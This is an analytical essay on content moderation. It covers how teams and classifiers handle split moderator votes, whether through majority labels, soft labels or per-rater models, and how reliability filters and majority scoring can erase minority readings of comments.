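### Reasons to leave a rule open

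Clearer rules have drawbacks. If the guidelines for Rule 2 became a list of banned phrases, a user could avoid "you lack reading comprehension" and write "I'll use shorter words this time". The list would also catch someone quoting the phrase to complain about it, much as AutoModerator removed comments for containing a listed word. Moderators also disagree about how much to publish. An interview study that Koshy and colleagues cite found that some value transparency, while others worry that it only encourages more bad behaviour.

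Some communities also want moderators to use discretion. A moderator of a fan-fiction forum told Koshy and colleagues that senior moderators had enough goodwill to shut down an argument that a newer colleague could not, and approved of this inconsistency. The moderator of a pregnancy support forum said that consensus was hard to reach and not always worth the effort. A moderator of r/ChangeMyView disagreed, saying that people of every political persuasion must feel they are treated fairly or they will stop taking part. Consistency probably matters more on a political forum, where users can easily suspect a moderator's motives.

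A rule can combine a clear default with an exception that requires judgement. The Motte, a discussion forum, treats a second account as grounds for an immediate ban unless the user has a good reason for it. Moderators can then agree on most cases and only need to judge the reasons users give.

A vague rule may also be popular because people imagine it applied in their own way. r/ChangeMyView's users gave Rule 2 an average of 4.1 out of 5, but their views on particular comments were only modestly correlated with the moderators' decisions. More exact wording would show some users that they disagree with the rule they had been supporting. The moderators could lose support as a result, though users would at least have something definite to object to.

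The most serious objection is that a team can raise agreement by adopting a rule that is easy to apply and wrong. Suppose r/ChangeMyView banned every comment that calls another user by a political label. Moderators would agree almost perfectly, and a classifier would learn the rule quickly. But the forum would lose comments such as "you're a Marxist, so how would you answer this objection?", which are part of the discussion it exists for. According to The Next Web (2019), strict enforcement of Rule 2 helps prevent the provocations that lead to feuds, but this comment is not a provocation.

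A team can look for this problem by asking moderators whether each comment breaks the rule as written and, separately, whether it should stay up. Ross and colleagues asked their participants a similar pair of questions. Those who had seen Twitter's definition gave different answers to the two in only 18 of 500 judgements. Participants who had not seen it called 40% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 18%. Moderators who have just read a new rule may likewise let it shape their view of what should stay up, so the team should ask some of them the second question before showing them the rule.

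## Training a classifier on split votes

Suppose ten moderators have voted on the Marxist comment and six would remove it. A developer can handle those votes in five ways when training a classifier: use the majority label, drop the comment because it is split, keep it with less weight, use the vote share of 0.6 as a soft label, or have the classifier predict each moderator's vote and combine the predictions. The choice clearly affects how confident the classifier is about comments like this one. Its effect on accuracy is smaller and less consistent.

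### What a majority label teaches

A classifier typically outputs a number q between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a comment breaks the rule. During training, a loss function measures how far q is from the label y, which is 1 for "remove" and 0 for "keep", and the software adjusts the classifier to make the loss smaller. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

loss = -y ln q - (1-y) ln(1-q)

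The majority label for the Marxist comment is 1, so the loss is -ln q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is -0.6 ln q - 0.4 ln(1-q), which is lowest at q = 0.6.

| Classifier's output (q) | Loss with the majority label | Loss with a soft label of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Suppose a classifier trained on soft labels gives a comment a score of 0.6, and one trained on majority labels gives it 0.9. If the site removes every comment that scores above 0.5, both classifiers remove this one, but they can differ at other thresholds. For example, a team might consider a wrongful removal twice as harmful as a missed violation. If q is the probability that the comment violates the rules, removing it has an expected harm of 2(1-q) and keeping it has an expected harm of q, so the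 team should remove it only if q is above two-thirds. At that threshold, the soft-label classifier keeps the comment and the majority-label classifier removes it.

Majority labels often exaggerate agreement less than the table suggests, because a classifier learns from many similar comments. If 60% of moderators would remove each of a thousand similar comments, and five moderators vote on each, the majority label will be "remove" for about 68% of the comments. A classifier that can't tell the comments apart will output about 0.68 for each. Where 80% of moderators would remove a comment, it will output about 0.94. These outputs are too confident, but they rank the comments correctly, so a developer could convert the outputs back into vote shares using a few hundred comments that many moderators have voted on. This works less well if the classifier has memorised individual labels, which pushes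 its outputs towards 0 and 1.

### Dropping split comments or giving them less weight

Some developers leave split comments out of training because the majority labels on them are unreliable. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) tested this practice on tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. Five paid raters labelled each of 10,753 tweets as offensive or not. The researchers trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on tweets with different levels of agreement and scored its predictions against the majority label using F1, which combines precision and recall.

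| Votes on the training tweets | Number of tweets | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 900 | 0.746 |
| 4-1 | 900 | 0.734 |
| 3-2 | 900 | 0.639 |
| 5-0 and 4-1 | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| All three | 2,700 | 0.745 |
| All three, with random labels on the 3-2 tweets | 2,700 | 0.719 |

Adding 900 tweets with 3-2 votes lowered F1 by 0.01, so dropping them saved labelling costs and did no harm. The raters were not simply guessing on these tweets, though, since random labels made the classifier noticeably worse. The classifier trained on the 5-0 and 4-1 tweets still did much worse on contested material, scoring 0.574 on test tweets with 3-2 votes and 0.860 on unanimous ones.

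Leonardelli and colleagues made every training set half offensive and half inoffensive, so their experiment also doesn't show how dropping split votes changes the balance between the two. In the full dataset, dropping all the tweets with 3-2 votes would remove 41% of those that the majority found offensive and only 23% of the others. A forum that dropped its split votes would have fewer violations to train on, and would probably lose more veiled insults than slurs.

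Weighting by agreement is a milder version of the same idea. The developer keeps the majority label and multiplies the loss by a weight, such as the gap between the two sides' vote shares. For the Marxist comment the gap is 0.6 - 0.4, so the loss becomes -0.2 ln q. This is still lowest at q = 1, so the comment still pushes the classifier towards certainty, but less strongly. An evenly split comment gets a weight of zero and drops out. There is little evidence on how well this works in moderation. In *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) mention one team that used weighting in a competition on offensive language. It came 21st out of 30, which may reflect that team's system more than the weighting.

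### Soft labels from a few votes

Soft labels need several votes per comment, and three votes give only a crude estimate of how many moderators would remove it. If 60% of all moderators would remove the Marxist comment, its soft label from a panel of three will be 0 about 6% of the time, 0.33 about 29% of the time, 0.67 about 43% of the time and 1 about 22% of the time. These labels average 0.6, so the errors cancel out over many similar comments, which is not true of majority labels. The classifier can therefore still learn the 60% rate, but it needs more comments than it would with larger panels. It will also learn to reproduce moderators' accidental votes. If moderators click the wrong button on 5% of obvious violations, the average soft label for an obvious violation will be 0.95 instead of 1.

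Another way to train on the vote share is to treat each vote as a separate example. Ten copies of the Marxist comment, six labelled "remove" and four "keep", have a combined loss of -6 ln q - 4 ln(1-q). This is ten times the soft-label loss, so the best output is still 0.6. According to *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), a large comparison from 2025 found that these two simple methods beat more complex ones. The comparison measured how closely a classifier's outputs overlapped with the raters' vote shares, not whether it made better decisions.

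*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) examines a third variant, in which the software draws one label at random from the vote share on each pass through the data. On average, this gives the same loss as a soft label. An ordinary moderation log with one decision per case can't supply soft labels, because the only possible shares are 0 and 1. But if a random member of the team handled each case, the label would also be a random draw from the vote share. About 60% of comments like the Marxist one would then be labeled "remove", and a classifier could learn that share from many such comments.

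In real logs, moderators choose which cases to handle, so the decisions are not random draws from the team. The label on each case also never changes, so a classifier that trains on the log many times may memorise the labels. Without repeated votes on the same case, the team can't check whether an output of 0.6 is right.

Studies differ on whether soft labels improve accuracy. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), majority-style labels gave the best F1, while soft labels gave probabilities closer to the raters' vote shares. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) found that soft labels gave a higher F1 than majority labels on three of four tasks, including toxicity, when the training and test data came from different sources. For images, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that soft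 labels added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy on an ambiguous set and less on a clearer one. The second study may be the most relevant to a site where users keep inventing new insults, because the site's classifier always faces comments that differ from its training data.

### Predicting each moderator's vote

Soft labels record how many moderators disagreed but not who they were. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept that information by predicting each rater's votes separately. They used 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network, that 18 raters had labelled as hate speech or not, with about three raters per post. In their best design, a shared language model converts each post into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each rater predicts that rater's vote from them. The loss is calculated only from the raters who voted on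 the post. For a new post, the classifier predicts all 18 raters' votes and outputs the majority label.

This model had an F1 of 59.5 measured against the majority label, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Precision rose from 49.5% to 59.0%, but recall fell from 68.8% to 60.0%, so the new model raised fewer false alarms and missed more hate speech. Raising the threshold of the model trained on majority labels would also have increased precision and reduced recall, and might have closed some of the gap in F1.

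The heads were more useful for estimating uncertainty. Disagreement among them predicted disagreement among the real raters better than the ordinary classifier's confidence did. But Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained a simpler model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, and it did about as well. A team that only wants to know which comments are contentious may therefore not need to model each moderator.

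Heads work poorly for raters with few labels. The Gab raters had labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. In a second dataset, about emotions, six of the 82 raters had each contributed fewer than 100 training labels, and the model with heads scored higher than the ordinary one on only two of six emotions. Without the raters who had 1,000 labels or fewer, it scored higher on four, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

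A moderation log with only one decision per case can still supply this kind of data, because it records who made each decision. Each case then trains only that moderator's head, so each head may have few examples. If the 19 moderators of r/ChangeMyView had shared the 3,369 decisions in the *Venire* training log equally, each would have made fewer than 180. A moderator who handles only blatant insults also provides no evidence of how they would judge the Marxist comment, so the model has to estimate their vote from their colleagues' decisions. *Venire* nevertheless predicts individual moderators' votes to decide which comments to send to a panel.

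Grouping raters who vote alike is one remedy for sparse data. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, measured how often each pair of raters agreed, sorted the raters into a few clusters and gave each cluster its own classification head. Across hate speech datasets in 13 languages, this approach had an average macro-F1 of 73.9, compared with 61.2 for training on majority labels.

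That gap is probably an overestimate. The majority-label classifier scored 21.0 on the isiZulu data and 47.4 on the English data, which are the same Gab posts. A program that gave every post the same label would do about as well on both, so training apparently failed. The median gain over the 13 languages is 6.4 points, half the average, and is probably a fairer estimate.

### The HateXplain comparison

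*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* also compared majority labels, soft labels and heads on the HateXplain posts, which have three votes each. Raters disagreed on almost half of the posts. On 405 of the 950 split posts in the test set (42.6%), raters were split between "hateful" and "offensive", and none voted "normal".

The researchers trained three BERT classifiers and scored them against the majority label. The third had a head for each of the 106 raters who had labeled at least 50 training posts, and it averaged the heads' predictions.

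| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on split posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on hateful/offensive splits | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy on split posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive splits | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

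Soft labels did not significantly change accuracy on split posts, and the heads lowered it. The paper concludes that changes in training can't solve the problem, and that researchers should change how they collect labels, for example by asking raters to score harm from 1 to 5.

The scores on split posts are weak support for this conclusion, because the majority is only two votes to one. Suppose a share p of all raters would call a post hateful and the rest would call it offensive. Three raters will split 2-1 for "hateful" with probability 3p²(1-p) and for "offensive" with probability 3p(1-p)², a ratio of p to 1-p. So if 60% of all raters favour "hateful", a 2-1 vote will favour it only 60% of the time, and even a classifier that always predicts the label most raters would choose will be marked wrong the other 40% of the time.

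If opinion on the split posts was typically that close, 58% is near the highest accuracy any classifier could reach, and better training could not have raised the score much. The majority-label classifier chose the dissenting rater's label on 29% of the split posts and a label that none of the three raters had picked on about 13%. The choices in the second group are fairly clear errors, so there was still some room for improvement. The researchers would need many more votes on the test posts to distinguish these errors from cases where the three raters happened to be unrepresentative.

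The result for heads also depends on the small amount of data each one had. The training set has about 46,000 votes, so the 106 heads had at most 435 each on average, less than a tenth of what the Gab raters supplied. Averaging many heads makes a classifier less confident about everything, so the drop from 0.71 to 0.50 doesn't show that the classifier had learned which posts were contested, although the smaller drop for soft labels is expected from the loss function.

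### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict individual votes, a developer doesn't have to count every rater equally. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for instance six women and six men. The program draws matching raters at random, predicts how each would rate the comment, and repeats the process 100 times to get a stable verdict.

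The training data are the public toxicity ratings that Koshy and colleagues also used. Most of the 17,280 raters had rated only about 20 comments, far too few to train a separate output head for each rater. The model instead uses a method from film recommendation, which predicts a viewer's rating from the ratings of similar viewers. Its inputs are the comment's text, the rater's identity and the rater's answers to questions about matters such as gender, race and politics. A site would have to collect those answers when people start labelling.

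Gordon and colleagues measured average error on the five-point toxicity scale. For individual ratings, their jury model had an error of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer per comment and 0.81 for a version that was given the raters' demographics but not their identities. Raters' personal histories therefore improved the predictions more than their group membership did. For the average rating of ten people, the jury model's error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. However, the jury model was told which ten people had rated the comment. That is fair when a team wants to predict the ratings of named moderators, but the result doesn't show that the model better estimates what moderators in general would say.

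Sixteen moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, designed juries for a fictional site. On average, their juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Raters had disagreed more about the comments whose outcome changed (46.4% of pairs of raters) than about the others (37.2%). The 13.6% figure doesn't measure whether the new decisions were better, and some of the changes may have come from the switch to a different model. A comparison with a jury that had the same make-up as the original raters would have shown how many.

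### The Learning With Disagreements competitions

Since 2021, researchers have run three competitions called Learning With Disagreements, in which teams train models on data that keep every rater's vote. The 2023 round, the most relevant to moderation, used four datasets covering hate speech in tweets about Brexit, misogyny in Arabic tweets, abuse of chatbots, and the offensive tweets from *Agreeing to Disagree*. The organisers ranked teams by the cross-entropy between their predictions and the vote shares, and reported F1 only as extra information.

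The top two teams both trained on soft labels, but so did some of the worst, as Leonardelli and colleagues point out. The best cross-entropy on the offensive tweets was 0.472, where lower is better. Cross-entropy can't reach zero when raters disagree. Based on the votes in the full dataset, a perfect prediction of every vote share would score about 0.34, and giving every tweet the average share would score about 0.64. The best score was therefore a little over halfway from the average-share score to the perfect one. When the votes on an item were nearly even, the leading systems' yes-or-no answers differed from the majority label 46% of the time, roughly as one would expect when a single vote decides the label.

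The choice of measure matters a lot when comparing results on the Brexit tweets. A team that ignored disagreement in training had an F1 of 90.2 and a cross-entropy of 0.474. Shahriar and Solorio (2023), in *SafeWebUH at SemEval-2023 Task 11*, trained on soft labels and had almost the same F1, 89.7, but a much better cross-entropy, 0.279. Part of that improvement came from using the raters' other answers about the same tweets, which a classifier on a live site would not have.

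Shahriar and Solorio also trained a separate model for each of the six raters and averaged the results. They report that this cut cross-entropy from 0.309 to 0.169 without improving F1, and that adding the raters' other answers cut it further, to 0.083. The last figure is hard to believe, because raters split on 31% of the Brexit tweets, and even if every split had been five to one, a perfect prediction would score about 0.14. Shahriar and Solorio may have calculated these scores differently from the official ones. The method also requires the same few people to vote on every post, which almost never happens in moderation.

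The 2025 round had no moderation dataset, and the nearest was a collection of Twitter and Reddit replies that raters had labelled as ironic or not. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) replaced cross-entropy with simpler distance measures and added a separate contest for predicting individual raters' labels. On irony, the winner was wrong about an individual's label 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that guess. Predicting how a particular person will read an ambiguous reply evidently remains difficult, even with examples of that person's earlier labels.

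### Language models that imitate particular moderators

The top two teams overall in 2025 used large language models. Both put examples of a rater's past labels into the prompt and asked the model how that rater would label a new item. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-place system, which used ten examples per rater and then combined the predicted votes into a soft label. The winning team also trained its model on more than 40 other datasets with disagreement, which helped only on irony. It found that raters' demographic details made almost no difference once their past labels were in the prompt. But a smaller model trained in the ordinary way was best at predicting individual raters' labels on two of the four datasets, each with only 500 items.

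This may be the most practical form of per-moderator prediction for a volunteer forum, since the team can easily find ten past decisions in a log and doesn't have to train anything. Skipping those examples and treating a language model's own uncertainty as a vote share would be unwise. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research from the same year in which the spread of language models' labels only partly matched human disagreement and differed between models.

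Every rater in the 2025 test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well any of these systems would predict a new moderator's votes. A new moderator has no past decisions to put in a prompt.

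## Whose judgement a majority vote leaves out

Suppose two of a forum's ten moderators read "you people" as an ethnic insult when one user says it to another, and the other eight read it as impatience. Whenever the decision on a comment depends on that phrase, the team votes eight to two to keep the comment. A classifier trained on the majority labels learns that the phrase is harmless, and its training data doesn't record that the same two moderators objected every time.

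Drawing panels at random from a larger pool doesn't help much. If 20% of the pool shares the minority reading, a panel of five will include none of them 33% of the time and a majority of them only 6% of the time. On larger panels they win even less often.

A soft label of 0.2 doesn't show whether the same people dissent each time. If two of the ten moderators dissented at random on each comment, the same pair would dissent on three comments in a row only about once in 2,000 times. A team can check whether the same people dissent only if it stores names with votes. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, showed that combining votes into one label can misrepresent the views of individuals and groups. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites their work for the finding that combined labels agreed disproportionately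 with white raters.

### How a reliability filter removes the minority

Dataset builders often drop raters who disagree with the others too much, assuming they are careless. Suppose 10% of the forum's comments contain "you people" and all ten moderators enter a label they didn't intend on 5% of comments. The eight moderators in the majority match the majority label 95% of the time. The other two also match it on 95% of ordinary comments, but on comments with the phrase they match it only when they make a mistake, so their overall rate is 86%.

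A filter that requires 90% agreement with the majority removes both careful dissenters. Pairwise disagreement on comments with the phrase then falls from 38% to under 10%, although nobody has changed their mind and the rule is no clearer. A moderator who gets one comment in eight wrong through inattention scores 87.5%, higher than either dissenter. If the majority removes only 5% of comments, a moderator who approves everything without reading it scores 95%.

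In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested filters of this kind on two datasets that still included known spammers. In DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of conversational AI, 123 raters each judged the same 350 items, and earlier quality checks had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was an opinion survey of 207 crowd workers, including 40 marked as spammers. The researchers scored each person's reliability in three ways and removed the lowest scorers.

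On DICES-350, two of the three scores helped identify spammers, but they worked best when the researchers removed only 2 to 4% of raters. On the survey, removing raters by any of the scores did no better than removing nobody. Once removals passed about 5%, every method moved the average answer further from that of the genuine raters. Most spammers were hard to distinguish from other raters, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, which can produce high agreement. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using other evidence, such as time spent on the task or test questions with unambiguous answers.

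The simulation in *NUTMEG* shows the same loss when a statistical model weighs the votes. It had 150 artificial raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five votes per item. Majority voting, the Dawid-Skene model and three related methods recovered the majority's label well, but did worse on the minority's label as the groups disagreed about more items. Giving each group its own correct label fixed much of this problem, though small groups needed many votes. Five votes per item were enough to recover the label of a group making up 30% of raters 92% of the time, but 15 were too few for a group making up 10%.

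The detailed guidelines that Röttger and colleagues tested produced 94% agreement without removing any raters. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, therefore goes too far when it argues that high agreement scores require eliminating divergent raters or labels. But a team could also reach 94% by eliminating them, and readers can't tell from the score alone which method it used. Röttger and colleagues also point out that when raters are asked for their own views, agreement can't measure how well any of them did the job.

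### What raters' beliefs and backgrounds predict

These examples assume that people fall into groups that consistently read posts differently from one another. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) looked for such groups among raters in the United States. In the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post.

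In the first study, raters' beliefs predicted their ratings better than their race did. On posts hostile to Black people, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs saw less racism (a correlation of -0.57), and conservatives saw less than liberals (-0.44). Black raters found these posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly. Racist beliefs accounted for about a quarter of the variation in raters' average offensiveness ratings, and race for about 1%, partly because only 13% of the raters were Black. In the second study, which was closer to ordinary dataset labelling, racist beliefs still predicted ratings of such posts, but race and politics did not.

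Sap and colleagues also expected white raters to find posts in African American English more offensive than Black raters did, but found no significant difference. In the second study, however, conservative raters found these posts more offensive and more racist. A developer who recruited more Black raters to protect speakers of the dialect might therefore change fewer labels than expected.

Later work has further weakened the case that demographic traits predict ratings. Many earlier analyses treated each rating as independent evidence, so one strict sixty-year-old who rated 50 comments counted as 50 signs that older people are strict. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four datasets with a model that gives every rater and every comment a separate baseline. In two of them, on hate speech and offensiveness, no trait such as gender, age or race predicted ratings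 by itself. An earlier analysis of the offensiveness data had found that such traits mattered.

Traits mattered more in combination with particular words. Older raters responded more strongly to hateful words, and in a third dataset women seemed to give higher toxicity ratings to comments with slurs about prostitution. But when Maurer and colleagues split that dataset's 4,309 raters into two random halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Their method also shrinks small effects towards zero, so it can't show that a trait has no influence. In the fourth dataset, the best predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the rater thought the comment was fine to see and whether they thought it should be removed, but both judgements are close to being toxicity ratings themselves.

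Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, conclude that age and personality substantially influence how people label hate speech. They asked 170 people to judge one hateful post and one neutral post on a long list of statements, such as "This post encourages violence." Only 27 of them were outside the 18-to-33 age group. The age groups failed only the strictest statistical test, which compares how widely answers scatter around the model's predictions. That result doesn't show that older people would remove different posts. They also argue that training raters increases agreement but removes meaningful differences, though their study did not train anyone.

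### Judging offence on someone else's behalf

A team that lacks members of some group might ask its moderators to imagine that group's reaction. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this, using 2,310 YouTube comments on American cable news videos. The 753 raters included 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents. About 20 raters judged each comment, including at least six from each group. They said whether it offended them and whether it would offend members of the other two groups.

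The table compares two ways of predicting a group's majority view on the general sample of 1,110 comments. The first uses another group's own opinion, and the second uses that other group's guess about the majority view. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa.

| Whose offence | Who judged | Kappa using their own opinion | Kappa using their guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.46 |
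| Democrats | Republicans | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Trying to take the other side's view helped very little. The researchers stress that Republicans were the worst guessers and the least understood group, but the differences are small. Each figure also comes from comparing the majority votes of panels that could be as small as six people. Two panels of Democrats would also disagree fairly often, so politics doesn't explain the whole gap between groups.

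People can agree about what offends a group and still be wrong. On 600 comments that mentioned abortion, Independents and Republicans agreed fairly well when guessing what offends Democrats (kappa = 0.57), but their agreement with what Democrats actually said was 0.00 and -0.05. A panel without Democrats could therefore have produced fairly consistent labels that matched Democrats' own answers no better than chance.

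Agreement between the groups' own opinions also fell sharply on the abortion comments, to a kappa of 0.05 between Democrats and Republicans. It was around zero for every pair of groups on another 600 comments about guns. Kappas this low don't necessarily mean that people disagreed on most comments, since one label may have been rare.

The same paper's noise audit ran nine classifiers of the time on three million comments. About half of the comments were flagged by at least one classifier, but only 0.03% by all nine. Eight of the classifiers shared a design and differed mainly in their training data. Much of the variation therefore probably came from differences in who had labelled that data and how offence was defined.

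### The case for applying the policy

A platform can reply that none of this should affect moderation, because a moderator applies the site's policy and not a personal view, just as a tax inspector has to collect a tax he dislikes. Users can follow a rule only if its meaning doesn't depend on who is on duty. When moderators read a rule differently, the platform has to reject someone's reading, because a comment must either stay up or come down.

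Letting the minority win also has drawbacks. Suppose a team consists of five groups of equal size, and each objects to a different 5% of comments. If every group had a veto, the forum would remove 25% of all comments, even though 80% of the moderators wanted to keep each of those comments.

People also distinguish between what offends them and what they think a site should remove. In the general sample that Weerasooriya and colleagues collected, Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove only 23% of the comments they found offensive, and Independents 17%. A dataset that records offence may therefore greatly overstate disagreement about removal.

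Weighting votes by demographic group is hard to defend when group membership predicts so little about how a moderator will vote. On real ratings of offensiveness, *NUTMEG* found no significant benefit from giving groups separate labels by gender, age, race or education. A Black moderator may disagree with most other Black moderators about a comment, and counting that vote as the group's view would misrepresent both the moderator and the group. Jury learning lets a developer choose whose predicted votes count, but the developer still has to justify the choice.

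This reply is convincing where the policy settles the case. But under Rule 2 of r/ChangeMyView, a moderator has to decide whether "you people" is hostile, and the condensed guidelines don't cover the phrase. The eight moderators who call it impatience are relying on their own sense of rudeness as much as the two who call it an insult, so being in the majority doesn't make their reading the policy.

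More detailed guidelines would reduce this reliance on personal judgement, but they can also build in one group's interpretation. Sap and colleagues note that researchers have found bias against African American English in some datasets whose creators gave raters detailed definitions or chose raters with similar politics.

### Harm, authority and knowledge of the language

People arguing over whose vote should count often confuse whom the post harms, who can best understand its language, and who wrote the rule, though these can be different people.

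The user addressed as "you people" and others in the same group who read the thread bear most of the harm, so they have a strong claim to be heard when a team decides what its rule should ban. They can still be wrong about whether a particular comment breaks the existing rule, because some hurtful comments are allowed, such as harsh but fair criticism of someone's argument.

The people who wrote the rule, such as a forum's moderators or a company's staff, have the authority to decide whether it covers insults to groups. But if they have never heard a phrase, having written the rule doesn't help them know how people use it.

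Interpreting a post's language depends partly on knowledge. If the two dissenting moderators have often heard "you people" used as an insult, the other eight may lack evidence that those two have. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared raters who belonged to the group a post was about with raters who did not. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to content about Asian people. Giving insiders more say would therefore not always lead to more removals. The comparison doesn't prove the insiders right, but they are more likely to recognise a reclaimed slur or a coded insult.

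How a team should handle the eight-to-two split depends on what the moderators disagree about. If they disagree about what the phrase means, the two in the minority can explain what they know and everyone can vote again. If they disagree about whether Rule 2 covers insults to groups, the team should clarify the rule. If they disagree about whether the rule protects the right people, the team should hear from users before changing it. Removing the two as unreliable would not settle any of these disputes.

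### Whether trained moderators divide in the same way

The studies of group differences described here used crowd workers and other paid raters, and most asked for personal reactions. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) came closer to real moderation by telling crowd workers that they were moderating for a real website that was banning political content. Some workers answered "Is this political?", while others applied Twitter's official policy. The researchers compared the answers with labels based on their own coding of the tweets, all of which came from accounts in a Russian disinformation campaign.

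A worker's political party had no significant effect on accuracy. Workers made more mistakes on tweets from accounts aimed at liberals than on tweets from accounts aimed at conservatives. Without the policy, they labelled 69% of the liberal-aimed tweets and 83% of the conservative-aimed tweets correctly. With the policy, those figures were 73% and 84%. The apparent improvement on the liberal-aimed tweets was not statistically significant.

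The best-known result is that politically mixed teams had more than twice the odds of labelling a tweet correctly. It applies to teams using a "one-yes" rule, which labels a tweet political if any member does, but the reported figures are hard to reconcile with that rule. A team using it should catch at least as many political tweets as its members do on average, yet recall was about 0.7 for individuals and about 0.4 for teams. The participant numbers are also inconsistent. The researchers hired 627 people and excluded 190 who did not consent, which leaves 437, but they report analysing 468. The result is therefore weak evidence for how to staff a moderation team.

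Training and a shared rule probably do reduce differences between groups of moderators. On r/ChangeMyView, moderators disagreed with each other half as often as ordinary users did among themselves about the same comments. But moderators are a selected group, and people who see a forum's rules very differently may never join the team or may leave it. Low disagreement could therefore reflect good training, selection or both.

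The r/ChangeMyView audit was also too small to reveal many minority readings. If four of the forum's 19 moderators shared a reading, a random sample of four moderators would include none of them 35% of the time. A larger audit of moderators from different backgrounds, with some repeat judgements, could show which readings a team's majority votes were discarding.

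## Scoring a classifier when the reference votes are split

Developers both train and test classifiers on majority labels, so discarding minority votes also affects how good a classifier appears to be. An accuracy of 80% means the classifier matched the majority on 80 of every 100 comments. It doesn't show whether voters were unanimous or split three to two on the other 20.

Resnick and colleagues imagine a company that gets this score from a language model and concludes that the model isn't ready. They usually advise dropping the majority label, scoring the classifier against one rater's votes at a time, and averaging the scores.

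### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose a forum's ten moderators judge two comments. Nine would remove the first, which calls another user a worthless idiot, and six would remove the second, the Marxist comment. Classifier A misses only the first, and classifier B misses only the second.

| Classifier | First comment (9 of 10 would remove) | Second comment (6 of 10 would remove) | Score against majority labels | Score against one moderator at a time |
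|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep | Remove | 50% | 35% |
| B | Remove | Keep | 50% | 65% |
| One that removes both | Remove | Remove | 100% | 75% |

Classifier A agrees with one moderator in ten on the first comment and six in ten on the second, an average of 35%. Classifier B agrees with nine in ten and four in ten, an average of 65%. The highest possible score is 75%, because the moderators disagreed with each other on both comments. Scoring against majority labels counts an error on either comment equally, although the wrong decision agrees with eight fewer moderators in ten than the right one on the first comment and only two fewer on the second.

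The two methods can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. If the test has a third comment on which moderators split six to four, and B misses that one too, A scores higher against the majority labels, 67% to 33%. B still scores higher against one moderator at a time, 57% to 43%.

Majority labels also inflate scores on close cases. If 60% of a large team would remove each of a hundred comments, a classifier that removes them all agrees with 60% of the team's votes. Its average score would be about 65% against the majority of three voters and about 85% against the majority of twenty-five, even though the classifier and the moderators' opinions are the same each time.

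Scoring a classifier against individual moderators requires only one vote per comment, from a randomly chosen moderator. This gives the right score on average, and more votes only make it more precise. The scores will look worse than developers are used to. For example, the score of Gordon and colleagues' toxicity model fell from 0.97 to 0.73 after they adjusted for disagreement.

### Which scoring method to use

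Resnick and colleagues base the choice of method on two properties of the task. The first, objectivity, means that each case has a correct answer, whatever the raters think. The second, equanimity, means that every error is equally bad, no matter how obvious the case is.

| Does each case have a correct answer? | Is every error equally bad? | What to score against |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | One rater at a time |
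| Yes | No, errors on obvious cases are worse | One rater at a time |
| Yes | Yes, and the correct answers are available | The correct answers |
| Yes | Yes, but the correct answers are unavailable | No method is justified |

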